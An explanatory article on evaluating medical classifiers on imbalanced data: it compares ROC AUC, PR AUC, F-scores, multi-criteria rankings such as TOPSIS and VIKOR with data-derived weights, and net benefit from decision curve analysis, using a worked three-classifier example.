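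The formulas differ mainly in that PR AUC divides the false positive rate by the share of patients flagged. A flags 0.4% of patients, B 3% and C 11.6%, so the same false positive rate would count 29 times as much at A's threshold as at C's. PR AUC is an average that gives much more weight to the patients ranked highest.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that imbalance is the wrong reason for choosing between the areas. The factor (1 − prevalence) is the same for every model tested on the same patients, so it can't change their order. That is correct, but prevalence also affects the weights through the share of patients flagged. If half the patients were ill, A would flag 5.1% and C 50%, and the ratio of their weights would fall from 29 to about 10. The lean towards high scores exists even without imbalance, but imbalance makes it much stronger in this example.

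Their second theorem concerns correcting a single mistake, where a healthy patient is ranked immediately above an ill one, by swapping the two. Every such swap raises ROC AUC by the same amount, which is 1/1,960,000 with 200 ill and 9,800 healthy patients. The gain in PR AUC depends on where the swap happens, and is more than 90 times as large near the 40th patient on the list as near the 1,160th.

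The theorem that correcting an error higher up the list always raises PR AUC more is slightly too strong. Suppose a list begins with ten healthy patients, then one ill, one healthy and one ill. Moving the first ill patient up one place raises the precision at that patient from 1/11 to 1/10, a gain of 0.009. Moving the second up one place raises it from 2/13 to 2/12, a gain of 0.013. Such exceptions occur only in parts of the list with very few ill patients above them, so the general pattern holds for any model that ranks reasonably well.

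This helps explain why undersampling raised ROC AUC but lowered PR AUC in the glucose models. The choice between the two metrics then depends on where in the ranking mistakes do the most harm. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR AUC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not at issue, as when chemists can test only the most promising molecules. For early cancer screening they recommend ROC AUC, because a screening threshold is low and the patients it misses have low scores. ROC AUC gives those low-scoring mistakes no extra weight, but it discounts them less than PR AUC does.

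### Groups with different prevalence

The same emphasis on high scores can affect fairness. If a condition is common in one group of patients and rare in another, and the model's predicted risks are accurate for the second group, patients in the second group will mostly have low scores. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the condition's prevalence in the second group approaches zero, the single fix that most improves PR AUC will almost certainly involve two patients from the first group.

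They tested the idea by simulating two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1% and a starting ROC AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen metric. In a more realistic version, they shuffled all the scores slightly and kept the best of 15 shuffles at each step. Selecting on ROC AUC improved both groups together. Selecting on PR AUC favoured the group with the higher prevalence, and in the shuffling version the other group's ranking got worse. However, the shuffling runs had only 100 people in each group, so the group with 1% prevalence had about one positive case.

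The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained XGBoost models on four public datasets, one of them from intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. For each of the eight comparisons, they tested whether models with a higher overall PR AUC also had a larger gap in ROC AUC between the groups. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but when prevalences differed more, PR AUC tracked the gap more closely than ROC AUC did. The correlation between the size of this effect and the difference in prevalence was 0.905.

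The correlation is strong but comes from few data points, and none of the datasets had a prevalence ratio near the fivefold one in the simulation. The theorem also assumes perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group, which McDermott and colleagues list among its main limitations. A hospital whose patients differ widely in risk has reason to check each group separately, whichever area under the curve it uses.

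They also searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with language models, to see how the advice spread. They found 424 that called PR AUC better than ROC AUC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was a 2006 paper by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich, which compares the two curves but never says that one area is preferable. These weak citations suggest that many authors adopted PR AUC without asking whether it suited their problem, though they don't make the claim false.

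### Does imbalance inflate ROC AUC?

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that ROC AUC does not change with the share of positives, contrary to the common complaint that it looks too good when positives are rare. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical ROC AUC was the same at all three prevalences, while its PR AUC changed drastically. Subtracting the baseline from PR AUC, or dividing PR AUC by it, did not remove the effect, because the size of the change depends on the classifier.

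Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve, using the same odds formula as for A, B and C. On this reading, the curve does not hide Saito and Rehmsmeier's 1,600 false positives.

The result depends on where the extra negatives come from. Richardson and colleagues drew them at random from the same population. When they instead added negatives with very low scores to a real antibody dataset, ROC AUC rose and PR AUC stayed the same. A medical study could add such negatives by recruiting young, obviously healthy volunteers as controls. Richardson and colleagues say that ROC AUC is right to rise because the problem has become easier, but a hospital might still want to know that its own patients are harder to classify.

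They also answer the point about the top of the list by noting that someone who cares only about high scores can compute the area under the first part of the ROC curve, for instance up to a false positive rate of 10%. This partial area distinguished the two kinds of simulated classifier that Saito and Rehmsmeier had used, and it didn't vary with prevalence. On the antibody data, a leading model beat a simple baseline by 0.02 on full ROC AUC, 0.07 on partial ROC AUC and 0.09 on PR AUC.

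A 10% limit on the false positive rate is lenient for a rare disease. C's rate is exactly 10%, while B's is below 2%. Someone also has to choose the limit, although Richardson and colleagues suggest that each field could agree on a standard value.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Richardson and colleagues object mainly to comparing PR AUCs from datasets with different prevalences, and they call the precision-recall curve "highly informative" for comparing classifiers on the same dataset. The hospital team is comparing classifiers on the same dataset, so its choice of metric depends less on the stability of ROC AUC than on whether the top of the list matters more than the rest.

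Published work hasn't converged on a single metric for imbalanced medical data. *MedMimic* (2025), on diagnosing fevers of unknown origin, uses ROC AUC as its primary metric because the classes are imbalanced. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects a classifier by PR AUC because positive cases are rare. Neither reason takes into account how a clinic would use the scores.

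*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both ROC AUC and PR AUC for problems in which the share of false flags must stay under a cap. ROC AUC places no limit on that share. According to the paper, PR AUC is based on the lowest share of false flags at each level of recall, whereas these problems call for the highest recall at each permitted share of false flags. The paper builds a third area metric from those recall values.

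### Recent evidence on how the metrics behave

Guillén-Teruel, Caracena and colleagues (2025), in *FILM*, looked for a metric that stays put when the minority share changes. They took seven datasets, in which the smaller class made up between 1.3% and 35% of cases, and resampled each to create versions with different shares. They trained logistic regression and random forests on every version, using several methods of handling imbalance, and correlated eight metrics with the minority share. The table combines each metric's correlations into one number for three of the datasets, where 0 would mean no correlation at all:

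| Metric | Covid-19 survival | Mammography | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1.25 | 1.17 | 2.96 |
| Geometric mean of recall and specificity | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.34 | 1.31 | 2.88 |
| Accuracy | 2.42 | 2.65 | 2.60 |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 2.71 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| MCC | 2.72 | 2.62 | 3.04 |
| PR AUC | 3.02 | 2.91 | 2.95 |
| F1 | 3.03 | 3.06 | 2.77 |

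In five of the seven datasets, the first three metrics in the table drifted least, as expected from their formulas, which use only recall and the false positive rate. They still drifted, probably because Guillén-Teruel and colleagues retrained the models on each version of the data, so the classifiers changed along with the test data. A correlation also measures how regularly a metric moves, so a metric that fell steadily from 0.91 to 0.90 would score as badly as one that fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

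The metrics often disagreed about which method of handling imbalance was best. The average rate of disagreement between pairs of metrics was 66% for random forests on the Covid-19 data and 52% for logistic regression on a speech dataset.

Guillén-Teruel and colleagues respond with a new score, a weighted sum of the existing metrics that gives the least weight to those that drift most. It drifts less than any of the eight, but low drift does not mean good performance. Because the weights differ between methods, random forests with oversampling score 0.00 on all seven datasets. They get that zero because their metrics moved closely with the minority share, regardless of how many patients they classified correctly.

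Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, report a case in which both AUC metrics barely differed between methods. They studied data in which positive cases are missing more often from some groups than others, as when people with severe depression are less likely to answer a survey about it. They simulated this by deleting 95% of the positives from the training data, mostly from one end of a chosen feature's range, and tested on data that was nearly balanced and had nothing missing.

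Hosseininasab and Shugan's own method had an average MCC of 0.58, compared with 0.35 for uncorrected models, and an F1 of 0.68 against 0.34. It also ranked first among 17 methods on balanced accuracy. All the methods performed similarly on ROC AUC and PR AUC, and they conclude that AUC metrics are much less informative in this setting.

The same results could also arise if the corrections mainly moved each model to a different operating point, as resampling often does. That would improve MCC, F1 and balanced accuracy even if the models' ranking of patients barely changed. The small difference in the AUC metrics would then be accurate, and moving the threshold might achieve much of the gain. Which metric is more informative would depend on whether the clinic can choose its own threshold.

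F1 needs particular care on such test data because, when half the cases are positive, a classifier that flags every case has an F1 of 0.67. That is nearly the same as the winning method's average, but the classifier's MCC is 0. One of the 17 methods is designed to maximise PR AUC directly. It scored higher than no correction on F1 (0.46 against 0.34) but lower on MCC (0.29 against 0.35).

### The exchange rate inside each metric

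Critics of this whole approach object that any single metric trades one kind of error against the other at a fixed rate, and that its users may never have chosen that rate. The rate is easy to calculate for the metrics that use a threshold. Suppose a classifier finds one more ill patient. The table shows how many extra false alarms would cancel the gain and leave the metric where it was, starting from each of the three candidates:

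| Metric | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| F1 | 11 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| MCC | 2.9 | 3.9 | 11.7 |

C finds 60 more ill patients than B but raises 800 more false alarms, or about 13 for each additional patient found. C scores higher on balanced accuracy because that ratio is below 49. The ratio would have to be below 1 for C to score higher on accuracy, so B is clearly ahead on that metric.

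None of these numbers has a clinical basis. The 49 is the ratio of healthy to ill patients in the test set, and at a prevalence of 0.1% it would be 999, even if the disease and the follow-up test were the same. The rates for F1 and MCC depend on how good the classifier already is. There is no obvious clinical reason why a missed cancer should count as much as 11 false alarms under one classifier and three under another.

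The areas under the curves have the same problem, though less visibly, because they average over thresholds that no clinic would use. Liu and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand, who showed that the meaning of ROC AUC depends on implicit and possibly inconsistent assumptions about how serious different errors are.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which few doctors would do, so a high score can mislead. In a medical example from Liu and colleagues, a random forest for diagnosing breast cancer had an average F1 of 0.953 and an average recall of 0.948. In one of the five test folds, recall was 0.929, so the model missed about 7% of the cancers there.

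Defenders of a single metric can reply that anyone who ranks B above C has accepted some rate of exchange, whether or not they write it down, and that a named metric at least lets others examine that rate. On this view, the remedy for a bad rate is a metric with a better one. The RARE25 organisers did something like this when they compared precision at 90% recall, as did Richardson and colleagues when they cut off the ROC curve at a chosen false positive rate.

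F1 is the β = 1 case of the F-beta score, (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), where a larger β gives recall more weight. Liu and colleagues suggest F2 (β = 2) for diagnoses where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

In the example, B still has the higher F2 score, at 0.55 against 0.46 for C. With β = 3, C leads by 0.61 to 0.57. A team using an Fβ score therefore has to choose β before it sees the results, and "recall matters more" is too vague a basis for choosing between 2 and 3.

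## The view that many metrics should be combined: TOPSIS with entropy weights

An F-beta score still depends on a value of beta that someone has to choose. Other researchers prefer to combine several metrics. They put the metrics in a table, called a decision matrix, with one row per classifier, and rank the classifiers with a fixed calculation such as TOPSIS. Some also derive the metrics' weights from the table.

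### The case for combining metrics

Supporters of this view point out that metrics disagree. García, Sánchez and Marqués (2019), in *Synergetic Application of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Models to Credit Granting Decision Problems*, looked at earlier comparisons of models that predict which borrowers will default on a loan, and found that the results often contradicted one another because the comparisons used different metrics. In one comparison, neural networks had the highest ROC AUC while support vector machines had the highest accuracy. García and colleagues conclude that relying on one metric can lead to a wrong choice, and that a ranking built from several is more consistent.

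Even when every metric is reported, someone still has to read the table and choose a model. Tormena, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Sex Determination in Cadavers Using Deep Learning Algorithms*, had 16 metrics for each of nine versions of an image classifier, or 144 numbers in all. Two people reading such a table could easily pick different models, and each could cite a metric to justify the choice. A fixed procedure for combining the metrics gives everyone who has the table the same ranking.

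When weights are calculated from the data, no one at the hospital has to say how much more recall matters than precision, so no one can adjust the weights to favour a particular model. Tormena and colleagues write that entropy weights eliminate "subjective biases". Quiroz Martinez, Moreira Bermello and colleagues used entropy weights and TOPSIS to choose classifiers that predict faulty software, and say in *A Hybrid Approach Entropy* that the combination makes the weights "more reasonable".

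A combined ranking that rewards being close to the best on every metric can also select a good all-rounder such as B, even though B doesn't come first on any of the four basic metrics.

The argument about consistency is weaker than it looks, because ranking by F1 alone is just as reproducible and a combined ranking still depends on which metrics the team includes. Supporters also disagree about where the weights should come from. García and colleagues see an advantage in letting analysts set the weights to suit the problem, which entropy weighting doesn't allow.

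*Framework for multi-criteria assessment of classification models* (Ziemba, Becker and colleagues, 2023) also points out that decision-makers who don't understand a ranking method may distrust its result or even feel manipulated by it. To address this, Ziemba and colleagues adjusted the settings of their own method until its ranking of credit models agreed with a team of experts' ranking. This may build trust, but it means the experts' judgement determines the weights after all.

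### Where the method came from

Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon introduced TOPSIS in 1981 as a general method for choosing between options judged on several conflicting criteria. The name stands for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, where the ideal solution is an imaginary option with the best value on every criterion.

People in logistics, manufacturing and marketing have used TOPSIS, usually with weights they chose themselves. Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023) write in *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* that experts use weights to express how important each criterion is, and that decision-makers define the weights in almost all practical applications.

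In 1948 Claude Shannon proposed entropy in information theory as a measure of uncertainty. It is highest when every outcome is equally likely and zero when one outcome is certain. Decision analysts applied the formula to the columns of a decision matrix, treating each option's share of the column total as if it were a probability. Here the formula measures only how evenly the total is spread across the options, because the values in a column don't describe uncertain outcomes.

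Researchers applied multi-criteria methods to classifiers well before these methods reached medicine. Ziemba and colleagues describe an early study by Peng and others that ranked 38 algorithms on 13 criteria, using ten datasets on software defects. In *Evaluation of classification algorithms using MCDM and rank correlation*, Kou, Peng and colleagues (2012) ranked 17 algorithms on ten criteria and 11 datasets, using five methods that included TOPSIS. The five rankings differed considerably at first, so they gave more weight to the methods whose rankings resembled the others.

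Song and Peng (2019) applied this approach to imbalanced data on credit risk and bankruptcy, where the cases that matter are also rare. They proposed judging classifiers on several metrics at once.

The number of criteria varies widely. In the studies that Ziemba and colleagues reviewed, it ran from 3 to 16.

### Calculating the entropy weights

The procedure starts with the decision matrix. Here it has three rows and four columns, and all four criteria are better when high:

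| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.998 |
| B | 0.974 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.982 |
| C | 0.900 | 0.155 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The classifier that flags nobody can't join the table because its precision is undefined.

Let x be a value in the table, i its row, j its column, and m the number of classifiers. Calculating the weights takes three steps.

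First, divide each value by its column total to get a share:

p_ij = x_ij / Σ_i x_ij

The recalls add up to 1.60, so the shares are 0.10 / 1.60 = 0.0625 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.5625 for C.

Next, calculate the entropy of each column:

e_j = −(1 / ln m) × Σ_i p_ij ln p_ij

Dividing by ln m keeps the entropy between 0 and 1. It is 1 if all the classifiers have the same value and 0 if one classifier has the whole total. For recall, the sum is 0.865 and ln 3 is 1.099, so the entropy is 0.787. The formula only works with values that are zero or positive, so a criterion such as MCC can't be used when a classifier does worse than chance, unless its scale is shifted first.

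Finally, subtract each entropy from 1 and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

w_j = (1 − e_j) / Σ_j (1 − e_j)

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A, B, C | 0.343, 0.341, 0.315 | 0.474, 0.379, 0.147 | 0.063, 0.375, 0.563 | 0.347, 0.341, 0.313 |
| Entropy | 0.9993 | 0.913 | 0.787 | 0.9991 |
| 1 − entropy | 0.0007 | 0.087 | 0.213 | 0.0009 |
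| Weight | 0.002 | 0.288 | 0.707 | 0.003 |

Recall gets 71% of the weight, precision 29%, and accuracy and specificity together about half a percent. The reasoning is that a criterion on which all the options score the same can't help anyone choose between them, so the weight should go to the criteria that separate them.

That reasoning is sound when all the values in a column are identical. But recall gets its large weight here because A's recall happens to be so low, not because anyone judged how serious it is to miss a patient.

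### From weights to a ranking

TOPSIS now puts the columns on a common scale. The usual method, vector normalization, divides each value by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column, and then the weight multiplies the result:

r_ij = x_ij / √(Σ_i x_ij²)

v_ij = w_j × r_ij

For recall, the square root is √(0.01 + 0.36 + 0.81) = 1.086. C's normalized recall is 0.90 / 1.086 = 0.829, and its weighted recall is 0.707 × 0.829 = 0.586.

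The best point takes the highest weighted value from each column and the worst point takes the lowest. (For a criterion that is better when low, such as the false positive rate, it is the other way round.) The distance from a classifier to each point is the ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each criterion:

distance to best = √[Σ_j (v_ij − best_j)²]

distance to worst = √[Σ_j (v_ij − worst_j)²]

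closeness = distance to worst / (distance to best + distance to worst)

| | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Distance to best | Distance to worst | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.521 | 0.151 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.175 | 0.391 | 0.200 | 0.343 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.068 | 0.586 | 0.151 | 0.521 | 0.78 |

The table leaves out accuracy and specificity because their weighted values are all about 0.001 or 0.002. C ranks first because its very high recall outweighs its poor precision. C raises 800 more false alarms than B, but these lower its score only through precision.

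A has the best accuracy, precision and specificity of the three classifiers and the worst recall, while C is the opposite. A's distance from the best point therefore equals C's distance from the worst, and vice versa, so their closeness scores add up to 1 whatever the weights.

Anyone programming the method from published descriptions should check the weighting step, which both Kou and colleagues and García and colleagues print with the raw value x where the normalized value r belongs. This must be a misprint, because the normalized values would otherwise serve no purpose. With equal weights, the formula as printed would put C first in this example instead of B.

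### Other weights, other winners

If the team gives each criterion a weight of 0.25 and changes nothing else, the closeness scores become 0.42 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.58 for C, so B now ranks first. The team's choice between B and C therefore depends entirely on the weights.

If the team uses only precision and recall, A ranks first when recall has less than about 24% of the weight, B ranks first between 24% and 56%, and C ranks first above that. Entropy weighting gives recall well over 56%, so C ranks first.

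CRITIC (Criteria Importance Through Intercriteria Correlation) is another way to derive weights from the data. It rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies the column's standard deviation by the sum of (1 − correlation) over all the other columns. A criterion gets more weight if it varies more, and less if it moves with the others, because it then adds little new information. In the example, recall gets the most weight because its correlation with each of the other three criteria is between −0.83 and −0.93.

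MEREC, the Method based on the Removal Effects of Criteria, gives every option an overall score, then removes each criterion in turn and adds up how much the scores change. The criteria whose removal changes the scores most receive the largest weights.

Using each set of weights in TOPSIS gives the following results:

| Source of weights | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Closeness of A, B, C | First |
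|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42, 0.65, 0.58 | B |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.22, 0.63, 0.78 | C |
| CRITIC | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.20, 0.63, 0.80 | C |
| MEREC | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.27, 0.64, 0.73 | C |

The three data-driven methods all rank C first because of the same column of recall values, in which A scores 0.10 and C scores 0.90. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that C is the better classifier, and it gives a clinician who thinks C raises too many false alarms no reason to change her mind.

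C gets its highest closeness score under CRITIC weights, even though recall has less than half the weight. Most of the rest goes to specificity and accuracy, which measure much of the same thing at this prevalence. After vector normalization, the best and worst accuracy differ by only 0.05, compared with 0.52 for precision and 0.74 for recall. Weight on accuracy or specificity therefore has little effect, and C loses little by being worst on both.

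### VIKOR

VIKOR is another ranking method that researchers often use alongside TOPSIS. Serafim Opricovic developed it, and its Serbian name means multi-criteria optimization and compromise solution. It measures how far each option falls short of the best value on every criterion, as a fraction of the gap between best and worst:

shortfall = (best − value) / (best − worst)

It then calculates two numbers for each option, S and R. S is the weighted sum of the shortfalls, so an option with a low S does well overall. R is the largest single weighted shortfall, so a low R means the option has no serious weakness. The method then rescales S and R to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, usually by averaging, into a final index, Q, where lower is better.

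With the entropy weights, the three candidates come out as follows:

| | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

C has the smaller total shortfall, but B has the less serious worst weakness. C's Q is slightly lower, so it ranks first.

Unlike TOPSIS, VIKOR has a rule for deciding whether the leader is really ahead. As Kou and colleagues describe it, the leader's Q must be lower than the runner-up's by at least 1 / (m − 1), where m is the number of options, and the leader must also rank first on S or R. With three options, the required gap is 0.5. C and B differ by only 0.04, so both would be compromise solutions and the team would have to choose between them.

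Equal weights give a very different order. B is the clear winner with a Q of 0, followed by A with 0.52 and C with 1.00. C does badly because it has the lowest accuracy, precision and specificity, and VIKOR gives the lowest value on each metric the full penalty, even though accuracy ranges only from 0.90 to 0.98. At a prevalence of 2%, specificity almost entirely determines accuracy, so VIKOR penalizes C twice for nearly the same weakness.

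### Three medical studies

Medical researchers have used these methods on different problems. *OptiSelect and EnShap* (Chakraborty, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that predict stroke. *Ranking pre-trained speech embeddings in Parkinson's disease detection* (Klempir, Skryjova and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of turning recorded speech into numbers that a classifier can use. Tormena and colleagues wanted to identify the sex of dead bodies from CT scans of the skull and pelvis.

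| Study | Options | Criteria | Weights | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 8 classifiers | 4: accuracy, precision, recall, F1 | Equal | EnShap, the team's own model |
| Klempir and colleagues | 6 speech representations | 7: accuracy, recall, specificity, precision, F1, MCC, ROC AUC | Equal | Wav2Vec 2.0 in most tasks |
| Tormena and colleagues | 9 versions of one image model | 16: precision, recall and F1 for four classes and overall, plus accuracy | Equal for TOPSIS, entropy for VIKOR | The smallest model with default image changes |

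EnShap combines several simpler classifiers, which Chakraborty and colleagues chose with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. On the stroke data, EnShap came first with a closeness score of 1.000, and k-nearest neighbours came second with 0.789. A linear support vector machine scored 0.000.

EnShap's score of exactly 1 means that it was best on all four criteria, and the support vector machine's score of 0 means that it was worst on all four. Any set of positive weights would have ranked them first and last, and a team that looked at any single criterion would also have chosen EnShap.

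The four criteria also measure nearly the same thing on these data. F1 is calculated from precision and recall. Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the dataset with SMOTE, and about 46% of EnShap's test cases had a stroke, compared with about 5% in the original data. When the classes are nearly equal in size and a classifier makes similar numbers of false positives and false negatives, its accuracy, precision and recall are close. For k-nearest neighbours they were 83.4%, 82.7% and 83.8%.

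At the original prevalence, the values in the columns would differ more. EnShap's recall was 93% and its false positive rate was 8.4%, so by the odds formula its precision would fall from 90% to about 36%. This assumes that EnShap would do as well on real patients as it did on a test set that seems to include synthetic ones.

The table has a more basic problem. Each classifier's true positives and false negatives add up to the number of stroke cases in its test data. This total should be the same for all eight classifiers, but it ranges from 856 to 971, so they can't all have been tested on the same cases. TOPSIS can't detect this because it treats every number in the decision matrix as correct and comparable.

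**Parkinson's disease.** Klempir and colleagues ranked six speech representations rather than classifiers. Five came from different layers of Wav2Vec 1.0 and 2.0, neural networks that learn from large collections of unlabelled speech. The sixth consisted of six traditional measurements, such as variation in the voice's energy. The team trained six kinds of classifier on each representation, averaged each metric across the classifiers, and applied TOPSIS to the averages.

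They did this separately for reading aloud, free speech and single vowels, in English and Spanish recordings. The first transformer layer of Wav2Vec 2.0 ranked first for reading and monologue, and an earlier part of the same network ranked first for vowels. The traditional measurements ranked first for English dialogue, with the best average on five of the seven metrics.

This study did include a real conflict. In the English reading task, with 16 people who had Parkinson's and 21 who didn't, the two leading representations had these averages:

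| | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | MCC | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 1.0, extractor and aggregator | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, first transformer layer | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

TOPSIS ranked the newer network above the older one, although the older network led on four metrics and the newer one on three. Applying vector normalization and equal weights to the published averages for all six representations gives closeness scores of about 0.87 for the newer network and 0.85 for the older. This margin is small enough that normalizing the columns differently can reverse the order.

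Averaging over classifiers can also inflate a feature extractor's specificity. In the English dialogue task, the Wav2Vec 1.0 feature extractor had the highest average specificity, 0.89, but two of its six classifiers had a specificity of 1.00 only because they flagged nobody. Without those two, the average would have been 0.83. Their zero recall, precision and F1 counted against the extractor in TOPSIS, but their specificity still counted in its favour.

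Klempir and colleagues acknowledge that their seven metrics were highly correlated and that they tried no other weights. When metrics overlap, equal weights count some aspects of performance more than others. Precision and recall each have their own column, and both also affect F1 and MCC, so together they influence four of the seven columns. ROC AUC, the only metric that doesn't depend on a threshold, has one.

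Tormena and colleagues compared nine models for identifying sex from CT scans. They had scans of 141 bodies, 103 male and 38 female, and sorted the images into four classes: male skull, female skull, male pelvis and female pelvis. The models were very small, small and medium-sized versions of YOLO26, an image-recognition network, each trained separately with three methods of altering the images to add variety.

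Both ranking methods chose the smallest version with the software's default alterations. Its closeness score was 0.79, against 0.73 for the runner-up, and its Q was 0. Tormena and colleagues treat the agreement between the methods as support for the choice. However, the same version also had the highest accuracy, so ranking by accuracy alone would have led to the same choice.

VIKOR's own rule also leads to a more cautious conclusion than theirs. With nine options, the leader must beat the runner-up by at least 1/8 (0.125) in Q. The runner-up, a slightly larger version trained in the same way, had a Q of 0.089, so under the rule Kou and colleagues give, the two are joint compromise solutions.

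Further down, the two rankings differ. For example, one version is fifth by TOPSIS and seventh by VIKOR. We can't tell from the rankings alone whether the method or the weights caused the difference, because Tormena and colleagues changed both at once.

Half of the 16 criteria repeat information from the other half. The four class F1 scores are calculated from each class's precision and recall. Overall precision, recall and F1 are averages of the class figures. Accuracy is an average of the four recalls, weighted by the number of images in each class. The set therefore fails to meet non-redundancy, one of the conditions that Ziemba and colleagues give for a good set of criteria.

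Entropy weights do not correct for such repetition. If the team comparing A, B and C entered recall twice by mistake, its total weight would rise from 71% to 83%. CRITIC would reduce the effect somewhat, since it gives less weight to columns that are positively correlated.

The VIKOR results also show how unevenly entropy spread the weight in the CT study. The lowest-ranked version has an R of 0.273, and since R is a weight multiplied by a shortfall of at most 1, at least one criterion has a weight of 0.273 or more. That version's S is 0.986 out of a possible 1, so it was worst or nearly worst on almost every criterion, which limits the largest weight to about 0.287. One of the 16 criteria therefore had between 27% and 29% of the total weight, more than four times the 6% it would have had under equal weights.

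## The views that clinical costs should decide, or that close models should stay unranked

With the same table and method, equal weights put B first and entropy weights put C first. Some critics conclude that weights shouldn't come from the table. They want clinicians to state how many false alarms they would accept to find one more ill patient, and to rank the classifiers using that number. Others would leave classifiers unranked when the metrics conflict and nobody has agreed on such a number.

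The test set has 200 patients with the disease and 9,800 without it, so the numbers of true positives and false positives determine the other two counts in the confusion matrix. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, describe this as two degrees of freedom. Accuracy, precision, recall and specificity are all calculated from the true and false positive counts and the fixed class sizes. Hand and colleagues point out that combining these metrics in a weighted sum only creates another metric.

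### Expected cost and net benefit

The most direct way to state an exchange rate is to put a cost on each kind of error:

expected cost = FN/n × cost of a missed case + FP/n × cost of a false alarm

Here n is the number of patients, and "cost" covers any kind of harm, not only money. Suppose a missed case does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, C is the best choice, with an expected cost per patient of 0.136, compared with 0.170 for B, 0.344 for A and 0.380 for flagging nobody.

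Net benefit expresses the same trade-off in true positives. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that took clinical value into account, which the usual statistical metrics don't do directly, without the labour of a full decision analysis. The formula is:

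net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would act, for instance with a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the gain from treating someone who is ill and the loss from treating someone who isn't. Treatment is worthwhile when risk × gain exceeds (1 − risk) × loss. The two sides are equal when the risk is loss / (loss + gain), which is p. The odds p/(1 − p) therefore equal loss / gain, which is why they weight the false positives.

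A doctor who would act at a risk of 5% accepts 95 false alarms for every 5 cases found, which is the same 19-to-1 ratio as in the cost example. If a missed case costs 1 and a false alarm costs p/(1 − p), where p is the risk at which the doctor would act, expected cost equals prevalence minus net benefit. The two measures therefore rank fixed operating points in the same order.

The next table gives the net benefit of each operating point per 10,000 patients. Flagging nobody always scores 0.

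| p | False alarms accepted per case found | A | B | C | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 20 | 116 | 160 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 | 111 | 128 | −316 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 100 | 71 | −889 |
| 20% | 4 | 15 | 75 | −65 | −2,250 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 7 | 0 | −473 | −6,333 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −60 | −800 | −9,600 |

C is best when p is below about 7%, B is best from there to about 38%, and A is best above that. At 50%, A only equals flagging nobody, and at any higher p the team would do better to flag nobody. (At the other extreme, flagging everyone beats C if p is below about 0.2%.)

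The 7% comes from the 860 patients whom C flags and B doesn't. Of these, 60 have the disease, so B and C are equal when p/(1 − p) is 60/800, or p = 7.0%. Flagging the 860 makes sense only to someone who would act at a 7% risk. A team should prefer C if it would accept more than about 13 false alarms for each additional case found, and B if it would accept fewer.

Accuracy treats one missed case as equal to one false alarm, which corresponds to p = 50%, while balanced accuracy treats it as equal to 49, which corresponds to p = 2%. An operating point has a positive net benefit only if its precision is higher than p. C's precision is 0.155, so a doctor who wouldn't act below a risk of 20% would do better with no classifier than with C, even though C ranked first under entropy weights.

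A decision curve plots net benefit against p over the range that clinicians consider reasonable. The score threshold usually moves with p, because a doctor who would act at 10% should flag everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. If A, B and C are one model at three thresholds, and its predicted risks are accurate, its decision curve would be at least as high as the best of the three at every p.

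### Who sets p, and how

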